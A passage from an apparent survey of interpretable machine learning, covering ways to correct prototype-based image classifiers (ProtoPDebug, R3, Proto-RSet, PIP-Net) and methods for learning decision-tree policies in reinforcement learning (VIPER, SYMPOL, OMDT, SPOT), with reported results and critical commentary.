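When a prototype shows a signature or a patch of sky, the user can see a specific feature that the model shouldn't rely on. In ProtoPNet, the user can also remove that prototype by setting the weights on its similarity score to zero, because it affects the prediction only through that score. An ordinary image classifier may also rely on the sky, but it has no single part that a user could switch off to stop it.

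### Why deletion can fail

The last layer's weights are fitted to the full set of prototypes, so accuracy can drop if a user deletes some and changes nothing else. Bontempelli, Teso and colleagues (2022), in *Concept-level Debugging of Part-Prototype Networks*, explain why two obvious repairs can also fail. Refitting only the last layer helps little if the network relied mainly on the misleading cue, because its other prototypes may never have learned to tell the classes apart. Retraining the whole network can lead another prototype to detect the same cue, because the cue is still in the training photographs and using it still lowers the training loss.

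A model can also keep relying on a cue when the remaining prototypes are unchanged, as it did with the yellow square in Gautam and colleagues' stop-sign experiment. Those prototypes may already respond to the cue.

### Marking the relevant pixels

Another approach is to change the training loss so that using the cue no longer reduces it. IAIA-BL, a version of ProtoPNet for mammograms that Alina Barnett, Rudin and colleagues published in 2021, does this using radiologists' markings of the relevant pixels in some of the training images. The other images had only ordinary labels. The model first classifies the edge of a breast mass, for example as smooth or spiky, and then uses the result to estimate whether the mass is malignant.

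For n marked images, Bontempelli and colleagues give the extra cost as

penalty = (λ/n) Σ (A + B)

A = Σ ‖(1 − m)·a‖, over prototypes of the image's own class

B = Σ ‖a‖, over prototypes of all other classes

Here a is a prototype's enlarged similarity map, and m is 1 at relevant pixels and 0 elsewhere. Suppose the first two of an image's four pixels are relevant, and a prototype's map is (3, 1, 0, 2). If the prototype belongs to the image's class, only the last two pixels count, and the prototype adds 2 to the sum. If it belongs to another class, the whole map counts, and it adds √14, or about 3.7.

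Barnett and colleagues observed no loss of accuracy in classifying the edges of masses, compared with a black box trained on the same images. However, the penalty acts on the enlarged map, which can lie inside the marked area even when the score depends on pixels outside that area. Specialists also have to spend time marking lesions, and marking one lesion does not help to locate the lesion in the next image.

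### Forbidding a prototype

Bontempelli and colleagues' own method, ProtoPDebug, asks people to judge prototypes instead of pixels:

1. For each prototype, the program shows the user the training images that match it best, with the matching regions highlighted.
2. The user marks any match that looks like background or an artefact. The program cuts out the region, passes it through the backbone, and adds the result to a list of forbidden patches for one class or for all classes.
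3. The user can also approve good matches, which go on a second list.
4. The network trains further with two extra cost terms.
5. The user inspects the new prototypes, and the cycle repeats until nothing looks wrong.

The two extra terms are

forgetting cost = (1/k) Σ max s(p, f)

remembering cost = −(1/k) Σ min s(p, g)

Each sum runs over the k classes, and s is the similarity between a class's prototype, p, and one of that class's forbidden patches, f, or approved patches, g. If the closest match between a species' prototypes and its forbidden patches has a squared distance of 0.01, that species adds 4.61 to the forgetting sum (with ε at 0.0001). Moving the prototype to a squared distance of 1 reduces this to 0.69. The penalty applies throughout retraining, so it also discourages the species' other prototypes from drifting towards the forbidden patch, which simply deleting a prototype would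 not do.

The remembering loss is computed from the worst match between a class's prototypes and its approved patches. This helps the network keep good features, but it may also make the class's prototypes more alike.

In the first test, Bontempelli and colleagues used five CUB species and added a coloured square to the training photographs of three, using a different colour for each species. The test photographs had no squares. Given one forbidden example of each square, ProtoPDebug did as well as a ProtoPNet trained on clean photographs. IAIA-BL did worse, even with markings for every training photograph. Better tuning might have narrowed the gap, because IAIA-BL used the penalty weight from the mammogram study and other weights gave inconsistent results.

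The second test used five species whose natural backgrounds misled the network. The first prototypes showed branches and sky. After the user forbade the branches for one species, its new prototype showed a chain, which the user also had to forbid. After two rounds of corrections, the user accepted every prototype. The average F1 score, which combines what share of a class's images the network finds with how often it is right when it names that class, rose from 0.56 to 0.62.

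The third test was on chest X-rays, where a network can recognise COVID-19 from marks left by the equipment or annotators. Bontempelli and colleagues trained on 250 positive and 7,390 negative images and tested on images from different collections. Corrections raised F1 from 0.26 to 0.54, a large improvement but still a poor result. If the score refers to the COVID-19 class, as is usual, labelling every test image positive would give 0.51.

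ProtoPDebug assumes that a misleading cue can affect the output only if the prototypes respond to it. This is true of the calculation, but a user may still be unable to see the cue. Hoffmann and colleagues' model used image compression as a shortcut, but its prototypes showed heads and wings, which a user would probably have approved.

### Training on people's ratings

Li, Netzorg and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Prototypical Visual Explanations with Reward Reweighing, Reselection, and Retraining*, train a second network, called a reward model, to predict how people would rate a prototype. They call their method R3, after the three steps in the title. Crowd workers rated 700 highlighted regions in CUB photographs from 1 to 5, with six workers for each region. The rating depended mainly on how much of the region lay on the bird, and workers could add or subtract a point for how characteristic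 the body part was. The reward model learned from 500 of these regions to predict which of two regions people would rate higher, and it was right for 90% of the test pairs.

R3 then changes the trained ProtoPNet in three steps:

1. **Reweighing** moves poorly rated prototypes towards nearby patches with better ratings. It maximises Σ r/(100d² + 1), where r is the predicted rating of the prototype's match in a training photograph, between 0 and 1, and d² is the squared distance to the matching patch.
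2. **Reselection** replaces the worst prototypes, and any duplicates, with randomly chosen training patches of the same class that have good enough ratings.
3. **Retraining** adjusts the whole network with ProtoPNet's original costs.

At a squared distance of 0.01, a match rated 0.8 adds 0.4 to the sum in the first step, while a match rated 0.2 adds 0.1. The sum therefore increases more when the prototype moves towards the better-rated patch. If all the nearby patches show sky, the prototype has no better patch to move towards, so the second step is necessary.

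The table shows accuracy on CUB for three of the networks, each with ten prototypes per species.

| Backbone | Original ProtoPNet (%) | After steps 1 and 2 (%) | After step 3 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-19 | 77.6 | 50.4 | 79.6 |
| ResNet-34 | 78.7 | 58.1 | 80.2 |
| DenseNet-161 | 79.8 | 62.8 | 79.5 |

Changing only the prototypes lowered accuracy sharply, and retraining restored it. In five of six networks, accuracy ended up higher than it was before any of the three steps, so some of the gain may come from the extra training itself.

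A measure of how much of the prototypes' activation lay on the bird rose from 73% to 87% on average. It did not drop during retraining, although R3 has no equivalent of ProtoPDebug's forgetting loss to keep prototypes from returning to the background. This may be because the natural backgrounds in CUB are less useful for classification than a coloured square that identifies a species perfectly.

The workers rated one image at a time, so the reward model cannot detect a prototype that matches a head in one photograph and a wing in another. Li and colleagues also found that several highly rated prototypes could still converge on the same part. Elhadri and colleagues point out that both R3 and ProtoPDebug need prototypes with one clear meaning, because people find it hard to judge one that stands for several things.

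### Choosing among many last layers

With ProtoPDebug and R3, users must wait for the network to retrain before they see the effect of their feedback. Proto-RSet, the method in *Rashomon Sets for Prototypical-Part Networks*, avoids most of this wait by describing many alternative models in advance. For a given kind of model, the Rashomon set contains every model whose training loss is no higher than a chosen limit, θ. In most of the paper's experiments, θ is 10% above the lowest loss.

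Finding the full set for a ProtoPNet would mean searching through all possible backbones. Proto-RSet instead keeps the backbone and prototypes of one trained network and varies only the last layer. It lets each prototype count only for its own class, so a last layer is a list, w, with one weight per prototype. Gradient descent finds the best list, w*. Near w*, a standard approximation gives

cost(w) ≈ cost(w*) + ½ (w − w*)ᵀ H (w − w*)

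H is a table that records how fast the loss rises as the weights move away from their best values, separately and in pairs. The lists of weights with a loss of at most θ fill an ellipsoid centred on w*, a stretched sphere with one dimension for each prototype. Together, w*, H and θ therefore describe infinitely many last layers. With 2,000 prototypes, H has 4 million entries. If every prototype had a weight for each of 200 classes, H would have 160 billion.

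Suppose a network has two prototypes of the same wing, each with a best weight of 1. Let a and b be the changes to the two weights, and suppose that

rise in cost = 0.5(a + b)² + 0.0025(a − b)²

If the lowest cost is 0.20, the limit is 0.22, which allows a rise of 0.02. Deleting the first prototype and leaving the second alone (a = −1, b = 0) raises the cost by about 0.50, far more than allowed. Deleting the first and doubling the second's weight (a = −1, b = 1) raises it by only 0.01. In a real example from the paper, removing one prototype roughly doubled the weight of another, even though the two looked fairly different.

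To remove a prototype, the software keeps only the slice of the ellipsoid where that prototype's weight is zero. The slice is itself an ellipsoid, so the user can remove more prototypes the same way. If the slice is empty, the software reports that the prototype can't be removed without exceeding the limit. Users can also require a minimum weight for a prototype they trust. If too few models remain, the software can add randomly chosen training patches as new prototypes without retraining the backbone.

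The researchers tested Proto-RSet on images of birds, cars and dogs with six backbones. Given a trained ProtoPNet, computing the ellipsoid took less than 20 minutes in every case, and each removal took at most a few seconds. Removing up to 100 random prototypes left test accuracy the same or slightly higher. But the limit applies to the training loss, so it does not guarantee accuracy on new images.

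They also ran a user study with a ProtoPNet trained on bird photographs, in which the images of each of the first 100 species contained a square in a colour specific to that species. Participants used Proto-RSet to remove prototypes that focused entirely on the squares. The researchers then applied other methods to the prototypes that participants had chosen to remove. The table shows averages over 31 participants.

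| Method | Computing time (minutes) | Change in accuracy (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Proto-RSet | 2.1 | −0.5 |
| ProtoPDebug | 93.7 | +0.8 |
| Deletion with the last layer refitted | 8.4 | −0.6 |
| Deletion only | 0.0 | −6.4 |

Proto-RSet was about 45 times as fast as ProtoPDebug. ProtoPDebug was more accurate on average, but its results varied widely, with a standard deviation of 10.4 points compared with 0.7 for Proto-RSet. Refitting the last layer gave almost the same accuracy as Proto-RSet, but it only penalised the weights of deleted prototypes, so some of those prototypes still affected predictions.

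One participant had found all the obvious square prototypes. In the network corrected for this participant with ProtoPDebug, 21 prototypes still focused on squares, compared with seven in the one corrected with Proto-RSet. The participant had not marked any of those seven.

Accuracy was measured on photographs without squares, so removing the square prototypes did not make the network better at recognising ordinary birds. Proto-RSet chooses a different last layer but leaves the backbone unchanged. If the squares made training so easy that the backbone learned less about birds, Proto-RSet cannot correct this. The remaining prototypes may still respond to squares even if their images show none, as in the stop-sign experiment.

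### When the feedback is wrong

Participants in the Proto-RSet study removed 81 prototypes on average, far more than the 27 the researchers considered clearly wrong, even though the instructions were simple and the squares were brightly coloured. The results exclude 20 of the 51 people who completed the task, because they found too few of the 27 or removed more than two prototypes from photographs without squares. Feedback from an unscreened group would probably be worse.

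People may also reject features that look odd but help the network. Li and colleagues give the examples of texture and contrast, which a reward model could learn to penalise. Bontempelli and colleagues warn that a malicious user could corrupt a model, and recommend giving access only to trusted people.

The Proto-RSet researchers also corrected a network that sorts photographs of skin lesions into seven types. They judged that 10 of its 21 prototypes either missed the lesion or duplicated another prototype. Removing nine of them raised test accuracy from 70.4% to 71.0%. The software reported that the tenth, which seemed to respond to something irrelevant, could not be removed without exceeding the limit on the model's loss. When the researchers removed it anyway, accuracy fell to 57.9%.

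They count this as a success, because the software had warned them about an unreasonable request. But the result has another possible explanation. If the prototype responds to something irrelevant, the drop shows how much of the network's accuracy depends on a shortcut. The test images come from the same collection as the training images, so the shortcut would work on them too. Someone with medical knowledge would have to decide whether the prototype shows a real sign of disease, and testing on images from another clinic could show whether it still works there.

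### Skin lesions and fractures

Deleting a prototype is simpler in PIP-Net, because most of the model's weights are already zero and a user can disable a prototype without retraining. In *Interpreting and Correcting Medical Image Classification with PIP-Net* (2023), Nauta, Hegeman and colleagues trained it on two public datasets, one of skin lesions and one of bone X-rays, and on hip and ankle X-rays from a Dutch hospital. In the table, "abnormal" means a malignant lesion in the skin images, a fracture in the hip and ankle X-rays, and any abnormal finding in the public bone X-rays.

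| Images | Accuracy (%) | Abnormal images recognised (%) | Normal images recognised (%) | Prototypes used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skin lesions | 94.1 | 67.0 | 97.7 | 119 |
| Bone X-rays | 82.1 | 72.0 | 91.3 | 75 |
| Hip X-rays | 94.0 | 94.9 | 93.2 | 99 |
| Ankle X-rays | 77.3 | 76.9 | 77.8 | 29 |

The 94.1% accuracy on skin lesions is less impressive than it looks, because 88% of the test images show benign lesions and the network missed a third of the malignant ones. Nauta and colleagues consider its performance comparable to that of a standard black-box model, which recognised 75% of the malignant lesions and 90% of the benign ones.

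The skin collection also contains a shortcut. Half of the photographs of benign lesions, but none of those of malignant lesions, include coloured calibration patches. A network can learn that a patch means "benign", and might then misclassify a malignant lesion photographed beside one. Nauta and colleagues report that PIP-Net's prototypes revealed the shortcut and that people could correct the network by disabling them. Test accuracy would not have exposed the problem, because the test photographs contain the same patches. But the researchers chose this collection because of the patches, so they knew what to look for.

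The X-rays provide better evidence that prototypes can reveal unexpected problems. One prototype for ankle fractures showed casts and splints, which appear in follow-up images that the researchers had meant to exclude. A classifier could learn to use a cast as a shortcut for recognising a fracture. Another prototype showed text in the corner of some hip X-rays. In the public bone collection, a prototype for metal parts led to an image that contained metal but was wrongly labelled "normal". Some of these prototypes had no effect on predictions, so PIP-Net can also help people find problems in the data that don't affect the classifier's output.

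A trauma surgeon helped compare the hip and ankle prototypes with medical standards. Each prototype generally appeared at the same place in the body, and most of these places were medically relevant. One ankle prototype matched a recognised type of fracture, although the training labels recorded only whether there was a fracture. However, Elhadri and colleagues report that prototype networks for medical images often struggle to find the relevant region and learn many irrelevant prototypes.

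### From stored images to clinicians

More recently, Vasilakakis and Iakovidis (2026), in *From Image Latent Space to Fuzzy Rules*, also produced rules that doctors could inspect. They use a backbone already trained on images from inside the digestive tract and leave it unchanged. They group its latent patches into 5 to 15 prototypes per class and describe each new patch's similarity to these prototypes in words such as "low" or "high". Short if-then rules then classify each patch as normal or abnormal, and a vote across the patches determines the label for the whole image.

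On one public collection, the rules reached an AUROC of about 0.99, close to black-box classifiers using the same backbone. For classification, though, every patch of an abnormal image is labeled "abnormal" during training, even if it shows healthy tissue. Vasilakakis and Iakovidis acknowledge that the abnormal prototypes may therefore reflect the surroundings instead of the lesion. They tested accuracy on stored images, which does not show whether doctors would notice such a prototype or make better decisions with the rules.

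Barnett, Rudin and colleagues tested a prototype network with clinicians in a 2024 study in *NEJM AI*. The network sorts EEGs, recordings of the brain's electrical activity, into six categories: seizures, four other potentially harmful patterns, and everything else. It explains each prediction by showing similar recordings. Eight medical professionals classified 100 recordings from intensive-care patients with and without the network's help. Their average accuracy rose from 47% to 71% with help.

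This is much stronger evidence of practical value than accuracy on stored images alone, but it does not show how much the explanations contributed, because a network that gave only its predictions might have helped just as much. Comparing clinicians who see only the predictions with clinicians who also see the similar cases, especially on recordings that the network misclassified, would show whether those cases help clinicians reject wrong answers. The EEG study also measured only how well clinicians labelled recordings, not whether patients received better treatment or recovered more often.

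## Policies written as decision trees

The policy in the insulin example, to inject when blood sugar is rising or high and otherwise wait, is a decision tree with two leaves. A person could write it down because the right treatment was obvious. For harder problems, an algorithm has to find the tree, and there are two main methods. Distillation trains a neural network to act well and then fits a tree that imitates it. Direct learning searches for a good tree without a network to imitate.

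### A tree that balances a pole

Cart-pole is a standard test for both routes. A pole stands on a hinge on top of a cart, and at each step the agent pushes the cart left or right. It earns one point for every step that the pole stays up. The state has four numbers: the cart's position and speed, and the pole's angle and speed of rotation. This complete tree uses round numbers for illustration and does not come from a published experiment:

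```
Does the pole lean right by more than 2°?
├─ yes: push right
└─ no:  Does the pole lean left by more than 2°?
        ├─ yes: push left
        └─ no:  Is the pole rotating to the right?
                ├─ yes: push right
                └─ no:  push left
```

The agent following this tree pushes the cart to the side the pole clearly leans towards. If the pole is nearly upright, the agent pushes towards the side the pole is turning to. Pushing the cart right when the pole leans right brings the foot of the pole back under the top. If the pole leans right by 1° but is rotating to the left, the answer to all three questions is no, and the agent pushes left.

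A reader can also see that the tree never tests the cart's position and so has no rule for turning the cart back before the end of the track.

### Why policy trees are hard to learn

The algorithm that found the arrest rules learned from a table that recorded whether each person was arrested. Cart-pole has no such label for each push. If the pole falls after 60 steps, the agent earns 60 points, but that score doesn't show which of the 60 pushes was the mistake.

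The data also depend on the tree. An arrest rule can be changed without changing which people are in the table, but changing a test in a policy changes the agent's actions and therefore the states it reaches. The remaining tests may then apply to states the agent never reached before. A change near the top of the tree can reroute almost every state.

As with ProtoTree, strict yes-or-no tests rule out ordinary gradient descent. Fitted Q iteration, an older method, avoids gradients by repeatedly refitting a tree during training. Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, report that it scored only 104.3 out of 200 on cart-pole after 200,000 practice runs.

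### VIPER

Bastani and colleagues instead use a trained neural network to supply the missing labels, since it can output a good action in any state. The simplest way to do this is to record the states the network visits and the actions it takes, then fit a tree to those examples. But the tree will eventually make a mistake and reach a state that the network never visited, for which it has no examples. In *Optimization Methods for Interpretable Differentiable Decision Trees in Reinforcement Learning*, Silva, Killian and colleagues (2019) fitted a tree to recordings of a policy with a perfect cart-pole score of 500. The tree scored 66.3, which fits this explanation, although they did not isolate the cause.

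An earlier algorithm called DAGGER deals with the problem by asking the network about the states that the tree reaches. VIPER, Bastani and colleagues' method, adds a weight for each state:

1. Record the network in several runs, noting each state and the action it chose.
2. Draw a training sample from all the recorded states, picking those with high weights more often.
3. Fit a tree to the sample with CART.
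4. Run the new tree, and ask the network what it would have done in every state the tree reached.
5. Add these states and answers to the data, and return to step 2.
6. After a fixed number of rounds, keep the tree that performed best.

The weight measures what a mistake could cost:

weight = Q-value of the network's action − lowest Q-value of any action

If two actions have Q-values of 10 and 9.9, the state's weight is 0.1, because the choice hardly matters. If they have Q-values of 10 and 2, the weight is 8, so VIPER samples that state 80 times as often. Suppose the data contain 50 harmless states and one dangerous state, and the tree has room for a split that gets only one of these groups right. Without weights, CART would choose the split that gets the 50 harmless states right. With weights, the harmless states count for 50 × 0.1 = 5 and the dangerous state counts for 8, so CART would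 choose the split that prevents the more serious mistake.

The weight is cruder when there are more than two actions. If the Q-values are 10, 9.9 and 2, the weight is 8, even if the tree's only error is choosing the second-best action, which is worse by just 0.1.

Bastani and colleagues justify the approach with an identity. The return that the tree loses compared with the network equals the expected sum, over all steps of the tree's own run, of

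Q-value of the network's action − Q-value of the tree's action

How often a tree disagrees with the network is a poor measure of how much reward it loses, because many disagreements can have almost no effect and a single one can lose all of it. The performance guarantee in "Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction" applies to a version of VIPER with a smoother kind of model. VIPER itself uses CART, which does not meet the guarantee's conditions, so it is a heuristic.

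On the Atari game Pong, a VIPER tree with 769 nodes (tests and leaves together) got the perfect score of 21. DAGGER needed 7,967 nodes for the same score. For a score of 20, VIPER needed 127 nodes and DAGGER 3,459, so VIPER's tree had to be six times as large to gain the last point. On a version of cart-pole in which the cart also has to move right, a tree with one test and two leaves got a perfect score. The policy for half-cheetah, a simulated running robot, was much harder to compress. Its tree had 9,757 nodes and scored 4,014, compared with 4,189 for the network.

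### Proving things about the extracted trees

A tree with 769 nodes is too large for anyone to follow by hand, but Bastani and colleagues wanted trees mainly because computers can check them. A tree divides the possible states into boxes and assigns one action to each. If the task's physics are also simple, a program called a solver can check every possible state at once, whereas test runs only sample them.

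They tried this on a toy version of Pong in which the paddle defends the bottom edge and walls enclose the other three sides. The solver had to show that a ball starting in the upper half always returns there within 40 steps, provided it has a minimum vertical speed. Repeating the argument would then prove that the paddle never misses.

The first attempt failed because the solver found that a ball starting near the side could make the paddle swing back and forth and miss, even though the 31-node tree had played perfectly in tests. Either adding a test at the top of the tree or lengthening the paddle from 8 units to 9 fixed the problem, and in either case the solver proved in under five seconds that the paddle never misses. The paper's claim of a tree that "provably never loses" is true only of these repaired versions.

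For cart-pole, the solver proved only that the pole stays up for the first ten steps, starting from nearly upright and using a simplified linear version of the physics. Bastani and colleagues also wanted to prove stability, meaning that the pole settles back to the upright position. The extracted tree and its network both had perfect scores, because the reward only requires the pole not to fall, but neither was stable. They then distilled another tree, with a linear formula in each leaf, from a classical controller and proved it stable for small disturbances under approximate physics.

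For Atari Pong, whose exact rules of motion they did not have, they calculated how far a state could change before the tree's action changed. The calculation took under three seconds for each of five states. A tool for checking neural networks took between 12 seconds and nearly 11 minutes on four of these states and gave no answer within an hour on the fifth. The calculation shows that small errors in the input will not change the action, but not that the action is good.

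### Pruning a distilled tree

More recent work tries to make distilled trees small enough to read. Ringer and Tokic (2026), in *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning*, start with trees of up to 1,024 leaves and compare three ways of cutting them. The first two use only the tree and its training data. One cuts everything below a certain depth, and the other cuts branches whose examples nearly all have the same action. The third method counts how often the agent uses each node, removes a batch of the least-used ones and runs the smaller tree to measure its return. If the return falls too far, it restores the nodes, halves the batch and tries each half. This third method performed best in most tasks.

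Two settings limit how far the score may drop. Suppose a cart-pole tree scores 500, the tolerance is 2% and the floor is 90%. Each cut may then lose at most 10 points compared with the last accepted tree, and no cut may bring the score below 450. A tree that has already dropped to 480 could drop to 470 next.

In cart-pole, the final cut reduced the tree from eight leaves to six without loss of performance. In lunar lander, the agent fires engines to land a spacecraft. With continuous engine power, the return did not fall steadily as the tree shrank: it was 236.5 with 1,024 leaves, 137.9 with 116 and 206.4 with 32. Returns varied by about 100 points or more between runs, so the rise at 32 leaves may be partly luck.

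How often a rule is used is a risky guide to its importance, since a rule for a rare emergency is rarely used. VIPER's weights would favour the emergency state, but this kind of pruning keeps the rule only if the emergency happens during the test runs. Ringer and Tokic measured readability only by the number of leaves and did not test whether people understood the pruned trees.

### When imitation wastes a small tree

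A small tree may be unable to copy a complicated teacher, and trying to do so can make it worse than it needs to be. *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (Vos and Verwer, 2023) shows this with a game called frozen lake, in which an agent crosses a slippery 12-by-12 grid to reach a goal without falling into holes. The best unrestricted policy often passes through the right side of the grid, so VIPER used some of its tree's eight leaves to imitate the teacher there. But the tree was too simple to get the agent that far, so those leaves were wasted, and the agent fell into holes on the left.

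*Iterative Bounding MDPs* (2021), which presents another way to learn trees, notes that VIPER's trees perform poorly when they approximate the expert poorly. A better small tree might follow a different plan from the expert's, one that eight leaves can express, and direct learning can look for such a plan.

### Soft tests, hardened after training

Silva and colleagues use differentiable trees, whose soft tests send part of each state down each branch, as ProtoTree's do in training:

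share that goes down the "yes" branch = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(β·x − φ)))

Here x is the list of features, β gives each feature a weight, φ is the threshold and α sets how sharp the test is. If the test uses only the pole's angle and has a threshold of 2°, a lean of 3° sends 73% down the "yes" branch when α is 1 and 99.3% when α is 5. Gradient descent adjusts the weights, thresholds, sharpness and the action probabilities in the leaves to increase the return.

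The trained tree is hard to read because every test can mix all the features and every state reaches every leaf. Silva and colleagues therefore harden it by keeping only the feature with the largest weight in each test, making the answer a strict yes or no, and giving each leaf its most probable action.

Hardening a soft test can discard a variable that the decision depends on. Suppose a soft test checks whether 0.6 × angle + 0.5 × rotation is greater than 0.2. Hardening keeps only the angle and divides the threshold by the angle's weight, so the new test is whether the angle is greater than 0.33. A pole with an angle of 0 and a rotation of 1 passes the first test, since 0.5 is greater than 0.2, but fails the second.

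The table shows average returns reported by Silva and colleagues. In the wildfire task, two drones follow a spreading fire. The last task is a small battle in the game StarCraft II.

| Task | Neural network | Soft tree | Hardened tree | Tree fitted to recordings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart-pole | 500 | 500 | 499.5 | 66.3 |
| Lunar lander | 87.7 | 97.9 | −88.0 | −280.9 |
| Wildfire | −86.7 | −32.0 | −36.4 | −67.9 |
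| StarCraft II | 6.6 | 6.6 | 4.2 | −3.0 |

The paper's claim to equal or outperform a neural network in every task is true of the soft trees, but a person would read the hardened ones. In lunar lander, hardening lowered the score by 186 points. Vos and Verwer also tried these trees on their own test problems and left them out of the comparison because they did no better than random actions.

### Training the hard tree itself

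*Mitigating Information Loss in Tree-Based Reinforcement Learning via Direct Optimization* (Marton, Grams and colleagues, 2024) presents SYMPOL, a method that avoids hardening by using strict tests throughout training. Each test calculates a gradual value, such as 0.45, and rounds it to 0 or 1. Rounding has a slope of zero almost everywhere, which would stop gradient descent, so SYMPOL ignores the rounding when computing the gradient and uses the slope of the gradual value. Training can then raise 0.45 past 0.5, which flips the test's answer. The gradient is approximate, but the tree that earns the rewards in training is exactly the tree that the reader sees.

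Such sudden changes make training unstable, so SYMPOL collects more and more experience between updates, ending with 128 times as much as at the start. A separate neural network estimates returns during training, but the finished policy does not use it.

Marton and colleagues compared SYMPOL with hardened soft trees and with trees distilled by a simplified form of VIPER. The sizes are averages over their tasks, and the other columns show returns.

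| Policy | Nodes | Cart-pole | Lunar lander | Pendulum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SYMPOL | 50.5 | 500 | −57 | −323 |
| Distilled tree, depth 5 | 60.3 | 446 | −197 | −1,251 |
| Distilled tree, depth 8 | 291.6 | 476 | −150 | −854 |
| Hardened soft tree | 16.5 | 128 | −221 | −1,343 |
| Neural network | – | 500 | 241 | −191 |

SYMPOL's trees were smaller than the distilled ones and performed better in these three tasks. But in lunar lander, they scored almost 300 points lower than the network.

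One of its agents was trained in a small grid world where the goal was always in the top right corner and the lava never moved. The agent solved the task every time, but its tree had no rule for finding the goal. The agent had learned to keep an empty square on its left and avoid lava, which amounts to following a wall. When the researchers moved the goal and the lava, the agent got stuck. Neural networks failed in the same way, but nobody could have predicted this by reading their weights. Retraining on varied layouts produced a tree that made the agent look for the goal.

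Other direct methods avoid the gradient problem in different ways. *Iterative Bounding MDPs* changes the task so that at each step the agent can either test a yes-or-no condition on the state or act on the results so far. A neural network can learn the modified task, and its tests and actions form a tree. Marton and colleagues object that the modified task is harder to learn than the original. *Optimizing Interpretable Decision Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) improves a tree step by step with the methods used to fit ordinary regression trees. It reports results competitive with VIPER's, and in 4 of 17 tasks one of the tree methods beat the neural networks.

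### The best tree of a given size

If somebody can list every state of a task, with the probability and reward of every transition, an algorithm can look for the best possible tree of a given size and prove that no better one exists. Vos and Verwer do this with OMDT, which stands for Optimal MDP Decision Trees. (An MDP, or Markov decision process, is the mathematical description of such a task.)

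OMDT calculates how often the agent takes each action in each state, counting later visits for less. If x(s, a) is this frequency and r(s, a) is the expected reward, the aim is to maximise

return = Σ x(s, a) · r(s, a)

For every state s, the frequencies must satisfy

Σ x(s, a) = chance of starting in s + γ · Σ x(s′, a′) · P(s | s′, a′)

The left side sums over the actions in s, and the right side over every state and action that could lead to s. P is the probability of that transition. The equation means that the agent leaves a state as often as it starts there or arrives there. With γ at 0.9, an agent that starts in a state and never leaves has a total frequency of 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10. Through these equations, changing the tree's action in one state changes the frequencies of all the states that follow, so OMDT accounts for how actions change the data.

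Further constraints make the policy a tree. Each node must test one feature against one threshold, each state must follow the tests to one leaf, and each leaf must assign one action. In every state that reaches the leaf, the frequency of all other actions is zero. The result is a mixed-integer linear program, an optimisation problem with linear formulas in which some variables must be whole numbers. General-purpose solvers exist for such problems.

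Vos and Verwer gave OMDT and VIPER up to two hours on each of 13 tasks to produce a tree with at most seven tests and eight leaves. In the table, 0 is the return from random actions and 1 is the best return of any policy, however complicated.

| Task | States | VIPER | OMDT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blackjack | 533 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Frozen lake, 12 by 12 | 144 | 0.19 | 0.68 |
| Tiger chasing an antelope | 626 | −0.10 | 0.52 |
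| XOR | 200 | 0.34 | 1.00 |
| Tic-tac-toe against random moves | 2,424 | 0.80 | 0.43 |

OMDT matched or beat VIPER in 11 of the 13 tasks, and in seven it proved that its tree was the best of its size. Its trees performed nearly as well as the best unrestricted policy in eight tasks. In the other five, the search ran out of time, so it is unclear how much of the shortfall comes from the size limit and how much from the unfinished search.

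VIPER fails on XOR for a different reason than on frozen lake. In XOR, the right action depends on a combination of two features, and neither feature is informative by itself. OMDT's perfect score shows that a small tree can represent the teacher's policy. CART misses that tree because it chooses one split at a time.

A small tree can also perform as well as a much larger one. In a three-dimensional navigation task, a tree that exactly copied the best policy needed 68 tests, while OMDT's tree performed equally well with seven. OMDT's main limitation is its running time, which in the worst case grows exponentially with problem size. It took two seconds on a frozen-lake task with 16 states, but 42 minutes on a stock-keeping task with 101 states and 100 actions.

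### SPOT

Xiong, Chumpitaz-Flores and colleagues (2025), in *SPOT*, reduce this running time by splitting the problem into rounds. Each round begins with a current tree and calculates V(s), the return to expect from each state when following it. The algorithm then looks for a new tree that maximises

Σ w(s) · [r(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) · V(s′)]

where a is the new tree's action in state s and w(s) is the weight given to that state. The expression in brackets is the Q-value of the action under the old tree. Since V stays fixed for the whole round, each state's contribution depends only on its own action, and the equations that tied all the states together are no longer needed.

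SPOT searches for the new tree by branch and bound. It divides the possible trees into groups, for example by which feature the top node tests. For each group, it calculates an upper limit on the scores of its trees by choosing the best reachable leaf for each state, as if each state had its own tree. If this limit is 8 and SPOT already has a tree that scores 9, it can discard the whole group. Several processors can share the calculation because it treats each state separately.

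This made a single round much faster. For a model of the FireWire communication protocol, SPOT's search took 16 seconds on ten processor cores, while the general-purpose solver Gurobi took more than three hours on the same problem.

The improvement in the final trees was less consistent. Xiong and colleagues tested nine tasks with 256 to 7,958 states and gave each method an hour. In the "warm start" version, SPOT begins with a tree that OMDT found in five minutes. These are normalised returns for trees with up to eight leaves:

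| Task | States | OMDT | SPOT | SPOT, warm start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiger chasing an antelope | 625 | 0.813 | 0.841 | 0.653 |
| FireWire protocol | 4,093 | 0.049 | −0.010 | 0.638 |
| Wireless network, version 1 | 6,825 | 0.987 | 0.997 | 0.997 |
| Shared channel, largest version | 7,958 | −0.012 | −0.012 | 0.000 |

SPOT beat OMDT in five of the nine tasks with the warm start and in a different set of five without it. The paper says that the warm start "consistently outperforms" OMDT, but its results show lower returns in three tasks. Some of its percentages are misleading. A 506% gain in a smaller version of the shared-channel task was a rise from 0.0005 to 0.003. The improvement on FireWire is substantial, however. With up to 16 leaves and no warm start, SPOT beat OMDT in seven of nine tasks.

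SPOT's guarantee is also weaker than OMDT's. SPOT can find the best new tree for the values in one round, but those values describe what happens under the old tree. The new tree may lead the agent to different states and perform worse, so SPOT keeps the best tree from all the rounds. The proof that it reaches the best policy assumes that the tree is large enough to represent the best unrestricted policy, which a small tree often cannot do. In the experiments, each round was also limited to five minutes and adjusted only about half of the tree's settings.

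### Programs as a richer language

In Xiong and colleagues' tree for the tiger, the tiger moves up when its height is at most 0.4, on a scale from 0 to 1. They describe this as moving up when the tiger is below its prey, but if the antelope is on the bottom row and the tiger is one row above it, the rule sends the tiger up, away from the antelope. A tree that tests one feature at a time cannot directly compare two animals' heights. It has to compare each height with fixed numbers, and needs many tests to cover all the combinations.

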